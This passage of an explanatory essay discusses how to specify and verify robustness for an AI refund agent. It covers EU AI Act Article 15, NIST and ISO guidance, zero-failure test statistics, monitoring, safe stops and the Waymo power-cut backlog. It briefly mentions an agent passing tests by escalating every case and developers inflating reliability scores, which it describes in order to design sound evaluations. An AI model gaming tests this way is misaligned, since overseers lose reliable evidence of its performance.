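The requirement applies only when the agent can find out the correct refund. This excludes impossible cases, such as a blank field with no ledger to consult. It also means that handing a test case to staff counts as a failure. Otherwise, an agent could pass every test by handing over every case.

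The permitted loss is a fixed success rate because an agent that was already poor could easily meet a limit on relative degradation.

The severity limit is separate from the success rate because an average can hide a rare, expensive mistake. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason and treat it as a hard constraint. In their customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, so the shop has good reason to check payments separately.

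### What official texts require

Most official texts call for general resilience, and few address unseen conditions directly. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty of tolerance. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so it probably doesn't cover the shop's agent.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

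Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that this rule corresponds to robustness against accidental changes, including distribution shifts. One of their examples is a new X-ray machine that alters the format of its images. Deliberate attacks come under a separate rule on cybersecurity. Under the Act, a system can be "as resilient as possible" and still carry some risk, and the standard depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. But the Act sets no numerical level and doesn't define "consistent" performance.

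A renamed field could count as an inconsistency in the environment whether or not anybody foresaw it, but Article 15 doesn't mention novelty. Recital 75 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) comes closer, listing "unexpected situations" among the causes of harmful behaviour. It also suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not strictly binding.

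Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys.

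Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A change made by someone else, such as a new format in a database the system reads, would presumably not count as a design change.

The regulation cites delayed technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. These standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and its *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects to be covered. A provider that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

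The original deadline was April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional, temporary measure to speed up the work. Work on robustness is still far from complete. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists a joint project on accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate part on robustness. In December, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported that the first standard to gain official recognition under the Act covers quality management. Providers therefore have no recognised European standard for robustness.

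Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists an international series of standards, ISO/IEC 24029, for assessing the robustness of neural networks. But the Act regulates whole systems, and Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then the combined result. For the refund agent, the components would include a payment tool that silently ignores unknown fields.

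American guidance addresses unseen conditions more explicitly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". It extends this goal to uses that nobody initially anticipated, and calls for systems to minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It is now revising the framework.

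ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for instance because a car's sensors misread an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is more practical than requiring tolerance of everything, since an assessor can examine how thorough the search was.

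### Tests that the developers have not seen

The draft's two secret families are held out, so they should differ in kind from the listed ones. If the developers trained the agent on renamed fields, another renamed field such as `creditIssued` is a poor test of novelty. A better test replaces the price and the earlier refund with a single field for the amount still owed, so the agent must reason differently to reach the same payment.

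Somebody outside the development team should choose these families, as SAIL-ON's separate evaluators did. The families are no longer secret once the developers see which cases failed. The developers can then train on similar cases, so the testers need new families for the next release. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate fresh variations, and warn that developers can raise a reliability score without fixing the underlying weakness.

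Sampled tests can still miss a rare case that matters. Suppose 0.5% of orders have had two partial refunds, and the agent always counts only one of the refunds. The chance that 300 random test cases include no such order is $0.995^{300}$, or about 22%.

Software engineers handle such cases with unit tests, which are small checks of particular situations where they know the right outcome. For the refund agent, one test might use an order with two partial refunds, and another a record in which the refund field is missing instead of zero. A third could simulate a payment tool that reports success without sending any money. Testers pick each situation because a mistake there would be serious or likely, so the share of unit tests an agent passes isn't an estimate of its success rate in deployment.

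A language-model agent's results vary from run to run, so even five passes out of five are weak evidence. An agent that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five runs about one time in 20.

### What 300 successful cases prove

Suppose the agent fails each altered case with probability $p$, and the cases are independent. It gets through 300 of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

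$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 .$$

If the testers see no failures in about 300 cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For $n$ cases without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$.

A 1% failure rate may still be too high. After a renaming that alters every record, it would mean ten wrong refunds a day.

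The draft permits a failure rate of 2%. An agent with one failure in 300 cases passes, because the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.6%, but a second failure raises that limit to 2.1% and the agent is rejected. This rule would reject a good agent, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, about 44% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the shop could allow 12 failures at the same confidence, and that agent would almost always pass.

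The calculation depends on what counts as an independent case. If the testers run 60 cases five times each, and every case gives the same result each time, the sample size is 60, not 300, and the limit is about 5%. Repeated runs help measure consistency, but they don't replace new cases.

The same problem affects the perturbations. If all 300 orders use the new name `credit_issued`, the testers have sampled many orders but only one new name. With 30 names and ten orders for each, a cautious tester would treat the result as 30 trials if success depends mainly on the name. If there were no failures, the tester could put an upper bound of about 10% on the share of names that cause trouble.

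The result also covers only the kind of perturbation the testers sampled. If an agent passes three hundred tests with renamed fields, that puts no upper bound on its failure rate when the database starts storing amounts in pence instead of pounds.

The shop can't draw a random sample of whole families, because nobody has a list of all future changes to draw from. Even if testers could draw ten families at random from a large pool, and the agent tolerated all ten, it could still fail on up to 26% of the pool at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 families without a failure.

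Testing alone is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating this by trial would take about 300,000 cases without a failure. Enforcing the refund agent's £100 limit with a simple program is much easier than proving statistically that the agent will never exceed it.

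### Monitoring after release

The test results apply to the agent and its surroundings as they were on the day of approval. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests over time, since databases and tools change. Monitoring will also be a legal duty for high-risk systems in the EU. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers still need a monitoring system and a plan, but the Commission will publish a template as guidance by 2 September 2027 instead of imposing a binding one.

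A small audit may find a problem too slowly. Suppose 5% of customers who ask for a refund have already had part of their money back, so the renaming causes 50 wrong payments a day. If staff check ten random refunds a day, they have a 40% chance of finding a wrong one on the first day and a 92% chance by the end of the fifth, when the shop will have made 250 wrong payments.

A program that compares every payment with the ledger can find the first mistake, but it can't find every type. A refund for a coat returned after the 30-day limit may look normal in the ledger, so the shop still needs people to check some cases against the policy.

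Records of the agent's actions make it easier to repair the damage. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs among its controls, along with limits on what an agent may do through its tools. If the log stores the database version with each payment, the shop can work out when the errors began and which customers they affected.

### Limits, safe stops and the San Francisco power cut

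A requirement to tolerate every novel perturbation can't be verified, because no sample represents changes that nobody has described. Some changes also make it impossible to identify the right action. Listing the perturbations makes the requirement verifiable, but it then covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Keeping some families of perturbations secret from the developers helps only partly, because the testers still have to think of them.

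One solution is to require the agent to tolerate perturbations within stated limits and stop safely beyond them. Recital 75 describes this approach, and NIST's account of resilience includes systems that "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. The shop's draft also takes this approach.

The approach works only if something triggers the stop. The refund agent may not notice that it has left its normal conditions, so the draft relies on the ledger check. An unforeseen change could still cause losses that the check allows. The shop gets a limit on the cost of each mistake, which guarantees less than tolerance would, but the shop can verify it.

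Stopping can itself do harm, especially when many agents stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

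Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that their choice is the safest. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

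The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, and Waymo reports that the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, more signals failed at once. A test with one car at one dark junction could therefore have passed without revealing the problem.

Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited. Suppose, for example, that 25 requests arrive each minute and reviewers can answer only 20. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Even a slight shortage of reviewers makes the delay keep growing for as long as the spike lasts.

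According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and clearing them might mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross more decisively at junctions where the traffic lights are out, and it promised to improve its emergency procedures. Requesting fewer human checks should shorten delays, but the change is safe only if the cars' own decisions at those junctions are good enough.

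The refund agent could create the same kind of backlog. If a renaming sends all 1,000 of a day's cases to staff who can handle 150, 850 customers are still waiting at the end of that day. The draft therefore states how many cases staff can take and what happens above that number. The shop should test this part too, by altering every record in a simulated day instead of a few at a time.

### Stricter limits for more autonomous agents

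Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can catch mistakes that would become real failures if the agent acted alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They suggest an organisation could require minimum scores before it moves an agent from a restricted trial to full use.

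The shop might set its thresholds as follows. The last column gives the number of independent cases, all successful, that would support each threshold at 95% confidence.

| What the agent may do | Required success rate in each family | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for staff to approve | 90% | 29 |
| Pay up to £100 itself, subject to the ledger check | 98% | 149 |
| Pay any amount without a separate check | 99.9% | 2,995 |

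Making the required percentage slightly stricter greatly increases the evidence needed. The shop may find it easier to keep the ledger check than to prove that the agent can do without it.

The lowest threshold also assumes that staff catch mistakes. If the agent gets 10% of its drafts wrong and staff notice 80% of the errors, 2% of refunds are wrong. If staff get used to approving correct drafts and notice only half, the figure rises to 5%. The shop can measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many the staff approve.
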